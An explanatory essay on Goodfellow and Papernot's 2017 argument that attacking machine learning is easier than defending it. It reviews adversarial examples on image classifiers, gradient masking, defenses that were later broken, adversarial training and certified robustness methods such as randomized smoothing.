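# Goodfellow and Papernot on why attacking machine learning is easier than defending it

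## What the 2017 post argued

*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* is a blog post that Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot published on February 15, 2017. It is about how secure machine learning models, programs that learn from examples to label images or filter spam, are against inputs chosen to make them fail. Goodfellow was then a research scientist at OpenAI, which also published a version of the argument, and Papernot was a doctoral student in computer security at Penn State. They had built cleverhans, an open-source library for measuring how easily such inputs fool a model, and ran a blog alongside it.

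*Breaking things is easy*, the blog's first post, came out in December 2016. In it Papernot and Goodfellow described several kinds of attack and hoped for more effective defenses by December 2017. In the second post, published in February 2017, they tried to explain why defenses kept failing and asked whether anyone could expect better. They had no doubt that it was then much easier to design tricks that fool a model than to design a model that nobody could fool, but they took no position on whether this would change.

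### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model give a wrong output. The attacker doesn't have to start from an ordinary input and change it only slightly. Goodfellow (2018) insisted on this point in his published lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. He gave the example of a photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which he had taken with his phone to confuse a vision model.

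Most experiments use small changes anyway, because researchers need the correct label to score a model on an altered image, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies. So researchers fix a distance and let the attacker use any input within that distance of the original, a set called a norm ball. For images, a common choice is to let each pixel value differ from the original by at most 8 of 255 levels. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) identifies this as the limit in the most commonly reported test on RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers. Goodfellow called the norm ball a "toy game", useful for basic research but a poor model of real attacks.

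Attackers also differ in what they know. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, define a white-box attack as one where the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the model's parameter values. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to these internals and must rely on guesses or the model's outputs.

The post's opening illustration is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had altered it with a white-box technique that they named the fast gradient sign method:

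x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. J is the cost, which measures how wrong the model's output is. In ordinary training, a developer computes how J changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to lower J. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes only one gradient, ∇ₓJ, which measures how J changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. The attacker then changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises J.

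For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labeled the original a panda with about 58% confidence. It labeled the altered image a gibbon with 99% confidence, though the two images look identical to a human viewer.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the way models add up many small changes. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes push the sum the same way and shift it by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. With 3,072 values and weights of equal size, the aligned change moves the sum about 55 times as far as a typical random one (3,072 divided by its square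 root). Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though more complicated than a weighted sum, behave linearly enough for the attack to work. In one of their tests, it raised the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%, with changes that were visible but left the digits easy for people to read.

### Why defense is hard

Goodfellow and Papernot reviewed the defenses available at the time. Several of these turned out to rely on gradient masking, which hides the signal an attacker uses to work out how to change an input but doesn't correct the model's mistakes. Goodfellow and Papernot then offered two explanations for why machine learning is harder to defend than to attack.

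The post argued that defense is hard partly because the theory is lacking. Finding an adversarial example means solving an optimization problem, such as finding the x′ inside the norm ball that maximizes the cost function J. For a neural network, this problem is non-linear and non-convex. J can have many separate peaks, and a search that climbs one guarantees nothing about the others. Mathematicians have few tools for describing the solutions to such problems, so it is hard to prove that a defense rules them out.

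The same difficulty mostly doesn't affect the attacker because, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot explained a year later, an input can fool a model without being the worst possible input. The attacker needs only one input that causes a large enough error, while the defender needs an upper bound on the error that any input can cause. Testing cannot provide that bound. An engineer who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, but wants to know that at most n do. This explanation depends on the current state of mathematics, so it could in principle stop applying if the theory improved.

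Their other explanation is the number of possible inputs. They wrote that a model under attack has to produce a good output for every possible input, yet models work well on only a very small part of what they might encounter. They gave no figures, but the scale can be calculated for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes each image as 32 by 32 pixels in color, which makes 3,072 numbers, each stored in one byte with 256 possible values. That allows 256³⁰⁷² possible images, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸. A norm ball of 8 levels allows 17 values for each number (eight up, eight down, or no change), so the ball around a single photograph holds about 17³⁰⁷² images, or 10³⁷⁸⁰. This is a slight overestimate, because values near pure black or pure white have less room to change. Even a defender who secured the norm ball around each of the 10,000 images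 in the usual test set would have covered only about one part in 10³⁶¹⁴ of the possible inputs.

The size of the input space is only part of why machine learning is hard to defend. A program that adds two 64-bit integers handles 2¹²⁸ different pairs and gets all of them right, because addition has an exact definition that a programmer can write down and check. People use machine learning for tasks where they can't write the rule as explicit code, such as recognizing a cat, and a model that has learned from examples carries no guarantee on inputs far from them. Most of those 10⁷³⁹⁸ images are also meaningless static, and an error on static matters only if an attacker can profit from it. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot thought the numbers gave reason for pessimism, but they allowed that as models improve, the remaining errors might become too hard to find, particularly in a black-box attack.

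### One mistake, many tries

Both explanations describe the defender's burden. The post does not include the claim that an attacker needs only one input that works, though people often add it. Goodfellow made that point in the 2018 lecture, explaining that once an attacker has found one input the model gets wrong, nothing stops them from submitting it repeatedly.

Goodfellow worked out the consequences in *A Research Agenda* (2019). If a classifier gets 2% of ordinary images wrong and an attacker may submit 10,000 images, the attacker can send unaltered test images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 tries on average, and then repeat that image for the remaining 9,950. The error rate is then 99.51%. To keep the error rate under this attack at 5%, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000, which Goodfellow thought unattainable for many tasks. He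 concluded that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" once an attacker has found a weak point, and he urged research on models that keep changing while in use. A model that refuses any input it has seen before already defeats plain repetition, though an attacker could respond by adding a little noise to each copy.

The idea that attacking is easier than defending is older than adversarial examples. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson imagined a software product with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. In a year, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds one bug, while a defender who tests for 10 million hours finds thousands, but probably not the attacker's. Anderson put the chance that the defender has found that bug at 10%, but his assumptions give 1%, which strengthens his argument.

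The same reasoning affects how to interpret robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a norm ball. At 70% robust accuracy, each attempt has a 30% chance of success. Four independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, made the same point in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview. To an attacker, he said, 70% accuracy means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works".

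| Robust accuracy | At least one success in 4 tries | In 10 tries | In 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 34% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 4% | 10% | 63% |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if a failed try leaves the odds of the next one unchanged. That holds for an attacker who starts each try from a different random image and does not care which one gets through. Robust accuracy is also an average over random starting images, as Goodfellow pointed out in 2019. An attacker who can use only one image, such as a photograph of their own face, has a lower chance of success. Repeating the same attack on that image against a fixed model gives the same result all four times, so the chance stays at 30%. An attacker with a copy of the model has better odds than the table shows, because they can search for a weak image in private and succeed on the first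 live try.

Failed attempts can also have consequences for the attacker. Goodfellow compared a face recognition system at a guarded door, where each failure may end in arrest, with an automatic detector of fake images, where an attacker can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one passes. In *The worst truism in information security*, Alex Gaynor uses the risk of failure to argue against the idea that defenders must be perfect. In his view, defenders win when an attack costs more than it pays, and good monitoring means that a single mistake can expose the attacker. His objection is strongest where failures are visible and have serious consequences for the attacker, and much weaker where someone can query a model easily and anonymously.

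In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow gave most weight to who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. His example was the distorted text of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out software. The puzzle's designer, who is the attacker here, has to commit first, and machine learning had been able to read such text since 2013. When the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished defense and design an attack to suit it. Goodfellow called this the "main reason this topic is unsolved". Carlini agrees that moving second is an advantage. He doubts that he could write one attack that beats every possible defense, but he only has to beat the one in front of him, and he can spend six months on it. He also gives a case in which the defender may have this advantage, because somebody who plants malicious training data on the internet has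 to do so before the developer chooses how to filter it.

### The comparisons

Goodfellow and Papernot compared machine learning with other fields where attackers and defenders compete. They wrote that defenders seem to have the advantage in cryptography because, under reasonable assumptions such as a correct implementation, someone can send a message that an attacker cannot decrypt.

The comparison with cryptography is the most useful one Goodfellow and Papernot make, partly because it limits the argument from the order of moves. Going second is evidently not enough for an attacker to win. Cryptographers publish their algorithms, so their attackers go second too, but Carlini noted in the interview that researchers had spent 20 years trying to break AES, a standard cipher, and had largely failed.

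Machine learning security is still far behind cryptography, however. Carlini (2021), in slides for a talk, used a comparison from David Evans. Cryptographers expect an attack to succeed with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ and call a cipher broken at 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning the expected rate is one half, and researchers call a defense broken when the attack always succeeds. Carlini (2022) added that symmetric-key cryptography took less than six years to arrive at AES, while researchers were still publishing easily broken defenses against adversarial examples after more than six. He has described the field as "crypto pre-Shannon", meaning before Claude Shannon gave cryptography its mathematical basis. The field is immature and may yet mature, but one difference could remain even then. Cryptographers can choose a function because it is hard to invert, whereas someone defending a classifier has to match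 categories that already exist in the world.

As an example of an attacker's advantage in physical conflict, Goodfellow and Papernot noted that building a nuclear bomb is much easier than building a city that can withstand one. This is weak evidence about classifiers, because a bomb works by releasing more energy than any structure can absorb, whereas the change to the panda was too small to see. They also cited the second law of thermodynamics, arguing that if defending means keeping entropy, roughly disorder, below some threshold, the defender must eventually lose even with no enemy. The argument depends on that premise, but a trained model does not decay between queries. The second law also lets a defender keep disorder down locally by using energy, as a refrigerator does. Neither comparison identifies anything in machine learning that corresponds to the explosion or the rising entropy.

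Their last comparison is with the no free lunch theorem for supervised learning. According to the theorem, all learning algorithms do equally well on new inputs when their results are averaged over every possible dataset. With two classes, this is because for every way of labeling the world in which a guess about a new input is right, there is another that agrees with all the training data and makes the same guess wrong. Goodfellow and Papernot explained why the theorem does not imply that every algorithm is equally vulnerable to adversarial examples. The average includes worlds in which a panda with a little invisible noise really is a gibbon. Research on adversarial examples excludes those worlds by assuming that small changes leave the correct class the same, so the theorem in its usual form no longer applies. This argument covers only small changes. Their definition of an adversarial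 example is wider, and for inputs far from any known image a defender would need some other assumption.

### The two open questions

Goodfellow and Papernot ended the post with two open questions, one theoretical and one practical. The theoretical question was whether defending against adversarial examples was hopeless, like the search for a universal learning algorithm, or whether an optimal strategy would give the defender the advantage, as in cryptography and in differential privacy, a method that provably limits what a model reveals about its training data. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot later wrote that the answer depended on whether the no free lunch theorem could be extended to inputs that an attacker chooses. If it could, the attacker might have a permanent statistical advantage, and if not, the defender might have one for a broad set of problems. The practical question was whether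 anyone could build a defense that holds against a wide variety of attack algorithms, including ones its designer had not seen, which nobody had done by February 2017.

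## Experiments on defenses for image classifiers

Experiments can address the practical question Goodfellow and Papernot left open. In their post, they examined the two defenses that were then the most successful in tests, adversarial training and defensive distillation.

### The two defenses

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples labeled with the correct answer. For example, a developer takes a picture of a cat, alters it until the model labels it a vulture, and trains the model to label the altered picture a cat. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the idea in 2013, but making each adversarial example took too much computation. The fast gradient sign method required little enough computation that a developer could make new adversarial examples throughout training.

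Defensive distillation was Papernot's own defense. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from distillation, a technique for training a small network to imitate a large one. The defense changes how a classifier turns its raw scores for each class, called logits, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

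Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer follows four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run this network on the training images and record its probabilities. For one handwritten digit they might be 60% for a 7 and 40% for a 1.
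3. Train a second network of the same design to predict these probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Papernot and colleagues expected the probabilities to teach the second network which classes resemble each other, and so make its responses smoother. They tested distillation against an attack that alters a limited number of pixels to produce a wrong label of the attacker's choice. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

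### Hiding the gradient

Goodfellow and Papernot used a thought experiment to explain why results like these can mislead. A classifier rates an image 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat, so an attacker can work out which small changes raise the cat probability and keep making them. The developer then makes the classifier output only the word "airplane", which is the simplest form of gradient masking. The attacker now has no gradient to follow, because a tiny change to the image no longer changes the output. But the classifier still labels as a cat every image that it labeled as a cat before.

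An attacker can still find those mistakes with a transfer attack, which means making adversarial examples on one model and using them against another. The attacker sends images to the defended model, records the labels, and trains a substitute model to imitate it. The substitute has a usable gradient, and the images that fool it often fool the defended model too.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues, including Goodfellow, provided the evidence for this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They trained digit classifiers on commercial services run by Amazon and Google, then attacked them using only the labels the services returned. After 800 queries, they had a substitute model whose adversarial examples fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

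The researchers then tried the method on their own networks with the two defenses. Distilled networks resisted the fast gradient sign method when the researchers computed the gradient on those networks, but failed at all three temperatures tested when the gradient was computed on a substitute. The results for adversarial training depended on the size of the changes the network had trained on. Sizes in the table are on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

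| Change size in training | Change size in attack | Direct attack succeeds | Transfer attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

A direct attack uses the defended network itself, so it should do at least as well as an attack prepared on an imitation. It did much worse against the network trained on changes of 0.15, which suggests that the training had masked the gradient. The network trained on changes of 0.3 showed little sign of this, and Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on larger changes did prevent the transfer attack. In their post, Goodfellow and Papernot left out this limit and wrote that both defenses accidentally mask the gradient, which overstates what the experiment found about adversarial training.

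Goodfellow and Papernot compared the defenses that worked at all to a game of whack-a-mole, because each closed some vulnerabilities and left others open. A model trained on adversarial examples made in a single step usually resisted new examples of that kind, but it usually failed against examples made in many steps, which take more computation. Most of the defenses published over the next few years failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense they face.

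### The record of broken defenses

Defensive distillation had failed such a test before the post appeared. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced its apparent success to a side effect of the temperature, T. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, to make up for the division by T. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, these logits push one probability almost to 1 and the others almost to 0, and the gradient becomes tiny. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the likelier class. If the logits differ by 5, p(1 − p) is about 0.007. If they differ by 500, it is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

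After Carlini and Wagner corrected for the size of the logits and made two other small changes, their attack made a distilled network give the wrong label they had chosen on 96.4% of digit images. The same attack succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for the distilled one.

A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reached a 100% attack success rate on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, using three measures of distance. On MNIST, raising the temperature had no effect on how much they had to change an image. Distillation did make some attacks on CIFAR-10 harder. The average change per pixel value that an attacker needed, on the same scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.013 to 0.023, still below the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.031.

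The post cites neither paper. Goodfellow and Papernot accurately wrote that distilled networks were more robust to the two attacks Papernot had tried, but their readers would not have learned that a modified direct attack worked. Papernot later extended distillation to deal with its numerical instabilities, according to the 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*.

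Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ran the broadest of these tests in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They took the nine defenses that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof in papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and attacked each within the limits its designers had set. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these contained steps that have no gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

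Goodfellow co-authored one of the six, thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000) so that the network responds in jumps instead of linearly. In the workshop talk *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow (2017) presented large gains against direct attacks and listed the small gain against transfer attacks as a caveat. In the designers' own figures, the defense combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under direct attack but only 67% under transfer attack. Athalye and colleagues saw this similar mismatch as a sign of masking. A better direct attack cut accuracy under direct attack to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

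Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defense masks gradients, including that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based search does not. They cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense was sound. Some defenses that mask gradients show none of the signs.

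Goodfellow also co-developed adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to produce similar logits for an image and its altered version. He and his colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when an attacker could change each pixel value by 16 of 255 levels and aimed for a particular wrong label. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the models that the designers had released and found an accuracy of 0.6%. Much of the difference came from the number of steps in the attack. The designers' attack took 20 by default, and raising this to 100 already lowered accuracy significantly. The designers accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that their own figures came from other, unreleased models. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing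 Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the method may add some robustness, though far less than its designers had claimed, and that two variants that needed less computation added none.

| Defense | Images | Accuracy under attack, designers' test | Accuracy under attack, later test | Later test by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
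| PixelDefend (moves the image toward more typical ones) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Input transformations (such as rebuilding the image from clean patches) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet | 27.9% | 0.6% | Engstrom and colleagues |

The rows are not comparable because the designers chose different datasets and limits. Within each row, the second figure replaces the first, because a better attack can only lower the measured accuracy. Goodfellow had already described gradient masking in print when he helped develop two of these defenses, and it still distorted their tests, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the failures.

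### Adversarial training with a stronger attack

The two ICLR defenses that did not rely on masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The more important came from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who had first described it in 2017. They addressed the weakness that Goodfellow and Papernot had pointed out, training on cheap one-step examples, by training on expensive ones. In the notation of the fast gradient sign method, they looked for the parameters θ that solve

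min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where δ is any change that keeps the image inside the norm ball. The inner part is the attacker's problem: find the change that raises the cost most. The outer part is the developer's: choose parameters that keep even this worst cost low. The developer can only approximate a solution to the inner problem. Starting from a random point in the norm ball, the developer takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, moves back to the edge of the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. The model then trains on the result. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe ten steps as common practice on CIFAR-10, which makes each round of training about nine times as expensive as usual.

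Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Madry's CIFAR-10 model to 47% with changes of up to 0.031, which did not contradict its designers' claims. Athalye and colleagues also noted that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training a model against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against others. This partly answers the post's practical question. The defense held against attack algorithms that its designers had not used, but only within the norm ball used in training, and the model still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

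Researchers have steadily improved on it since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary models. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8 levels, which date from 2018 to 2024, correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy) and has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so an attack adapted to this model might lower its robust accuracy.

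The model's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier. Part of this gap comes from the choice of network. Ordinary networks of the same family score 95% to 96%, so the defense itself lowers accuracy by nearer two points. Bunzel estimated a higher average loss of clean accuracy, 7.6 points, for CIFAR-10 models tested at a limit of 8 levels, compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On ImageNet, at a limit of only 4 levels, the average loss was 8.5 points and the average robust accuracy was 46.7%.

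Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would close the remaining gap. They trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and reached 74% robust accuracy, a record at the time. They predicted from the trend across these networks that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however much computing power developers used. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best model had used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extends the trend to about a billion times more computation. It also assumes that training methods don't improve.

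They also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that people would get only about 90% right, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer looked like its original label. The attack had changed one picture of a horse so much that people disagreed with the label "horse". On images as small as CIFAR-10's, a change within the norm ball can therefore alter the correct class. The best model is about 15 points short of estimated human performance, and 25 short of a perfect score.

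### Influence on later research

Goodfellow and Papernot influenced this work partly through software. Their post linked to CleverHans, their library, which had working versions of adversarial training and the two attacks the post discussed. Carlini and Wagner used a slightly modified version of the library's code for Papernot's attack when they compared that attack with their own. Sharing the code gave researchers a common set of attacks to test against, but it also made it easy to test only with those attacks at their default settings.

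Goodfellow and Papernot helped write guidelines against this habit, with Carlini, Athalye, Madry and four others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) cites 17 papers that exposed wrong or incomplete tests of defenses. It advises designers to try as hard as they can to break a defense once they have finished it. They should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works and lacks only secrets that are easy to replace, such as random numbers drawn for each input. The paper calls resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defense an "absolute bare-minimum". The guidelines were published as a document that other researchers could amend.

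These ideas are still in use. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposed a new kind of classifier, warned that its design masks gradients and that a standard test would overstate its robustness, and then attacked it through several substitute models.

The changes in how researchers test defenses follow more directly from the papers behind the post than from the post itself. Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking in their black-box paper, with supporting experiments, and Athalye and colleagues cited that paper for the definition. Carlini and Wagner had already argued in July 2016 that designers should ask whether an attacker could adapt an existing attack. Goodfellow, Papernot and others also developed ensemble adversarial training, a version of adversarial training aimed at transfer attacks. Goodfellow reported in his 2017 talk that all top ten entries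 in one round of a defense competition had used it. The post clearly explained results that specialists could already find elsewhere, and added the thought experiment, the whack-a-mole comparison, and the question of whether the attacker's advantage is permanent.

### Whether research incentives explain the record

A rival explanation for the broken defenses is that researchers get more reward for attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy, and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. Zhang argues that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defense to work across many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the model slow or inaccurate.

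The ratio of attack papers to defense papers depends heavily on which surveys are included. One survey, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while another, on certified defenses (those with a mathematical proof), cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Adding up Zhang's figures for each survey, which count some papers more than once, gives a ratio of 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the first survey and rises to 1.92 without the second. The ratio also varies by field. Security conferences and journals published about twice as many attack papers as defense papers, but three of the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, published slightly more on defenses.

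Incentives could explain why researchers know more about how models fail than about how to protect them. They could also explain weak testing, since a designer who breaks their own defense may have nothing to publish. But they don't explain why the defenses broke. Three researchers defeated most of the ICLR 2018 defenses, at a conference that leaned slightly toward defense papers, and sound defenses would have survived any number of attackers. Adversarial training has also had attention, with six years of work and dozens of published models raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 47% to about 75%. The higher standard that Zhang describes is only partly a matter of custom. One successful attack disproves a claim of security, so reviewers could not relax the standard without changing what the claim means.

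## Mathematical guarantees and limits

In June 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot asked in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* what it would take to prove that a model is secure. They distinguished testing, in which an engineer runs a system under various conditions and looks for defects, from verification, which means showing convincingly that the system will behave well across a wide variety of situations. Security requires an upper bound on failures, which only verification can provide. Models of the time broke so easily that testing was enough to expose their flaws, but Goodfellow and Papernot expected better defenses to need verification.

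Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out two limits on what the verification methods of the time could prove. A verifier checked that a model gave the same label everywhere in a neighborhood around one input, but nobody can list all the inputs that need this check, because nobody can foresee every image a model will encounter. The neighborhoods were also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers used small norm balls, but the set of images that show a cat is much larger and has an irregular shape that nobody knows how to specify.

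Computation was another obstacle. A complete verifier either proves that a norm ball contains no adversarial example or produces one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a very common type, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that complete methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Larger networks need an incomplete method, which never certifies a fragile prediction but may fail to certify a robust one.

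### Guarantees from random noise

In the February post, Goodfellow and Papernot had suggested that designers might take inspiration from differential privacy, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or can do. Differential privacy is a property of computations that add randomness to hide individual records in a database. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any set of outputs by at most exp(ε), apart from a small allowance, so the output reveals little about that record.

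A year later, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) turned this into PixelDP, the first certified defense to work on ImageNet. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They presented the connection as new, and the post had not explained how to make it. PixelDP adds noise inside the network, runs the network many times on the same image and averages the scores for each class. If we ignore the small allowance, a change of the permitted size can lower the top score by a factor of at most exp(ε) and raise a rival's by at most the same factor. The label therefore can't change if the top score is more than exp(2ε) times the next one, which is about 2.7 times for ε = 0.5.

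Cohen and colleagues proved a much larger guarantee for a similar method, without using differential privacy. Their method, randomized smoothing, works with any classifier. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and reports the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose it gives the top label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Then no change smaller than R can alter the reported label, where

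R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof uses the worst classifier that fits these probabilities, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance d toward that boundary lowers the probability of the top label to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), which reaches one half when d is 0.64. Since the real classifier might be this worst one, knowing only pA and pB is not enough to certify a radius larger than R.

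Distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about 0.4 of a level out of 255. The ImageNet tests of adversarial training allowed changes of 4 levels per value, which is a Euclidean distance of up to about 6.1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Because the allowed changes differ so much, it is not comparable with the robust accuracy figures for those tests.

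Certified accuracy has risen considerably. Researchers found they could put a denoiser from an image-generating model in front of an ordinary classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, also trained the classifier on cases where the denoiser did especially badly, and reported a record certified accuracy of 74% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. They tested only 100 images, so the margin of error is about 9 points either way. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) brought differential privacy back into the method.

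Smoothing needs a lot of computation because a developer can only estimate pA, by running the network many times. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) put the usual number of runs at 10,000 to 100,000 per image. Even then, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which Hedayatnia and colleagues set at 1 in 1,000. Lin and colleagues proposed a much faster method, but it treats the network as approximately linear around each image, so its certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is.

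Developers can instead build a network whose scores can't change by more than L times the change in the input. Dividing the gap between the top two scores by L√2 then gives a radius within which no change to the input can alter the network's answer. Computing it takes only one run of the network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Their certificates have no chance of error, but they cover far fewer images.

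| Defense on ImageNet | Certified at radius 0.5 | At radius 1.0 | At radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 29% |
| Network with limited sensitivity, Hu and colleagues | not reported | 22.4% | not reported |

These guarantees hold against every attack algorithm, including ones nobody has invented, which is what Goodfellow and Papernot asked for in their post's practical question. But they hold only inside the norm ball. An attacker who rotates an image, covers part of it or takes a new photograph usually makes a change far larger than R, so the proof doesn't apply. Brau and colleagues also point out that a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a confidently wrong prediction can be certified too. An attacker who moves an image far enough may therefore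 get a wrong label with a valid certificate. Both limits that Goodfellow and Papernot described in 2017 still apply.

### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

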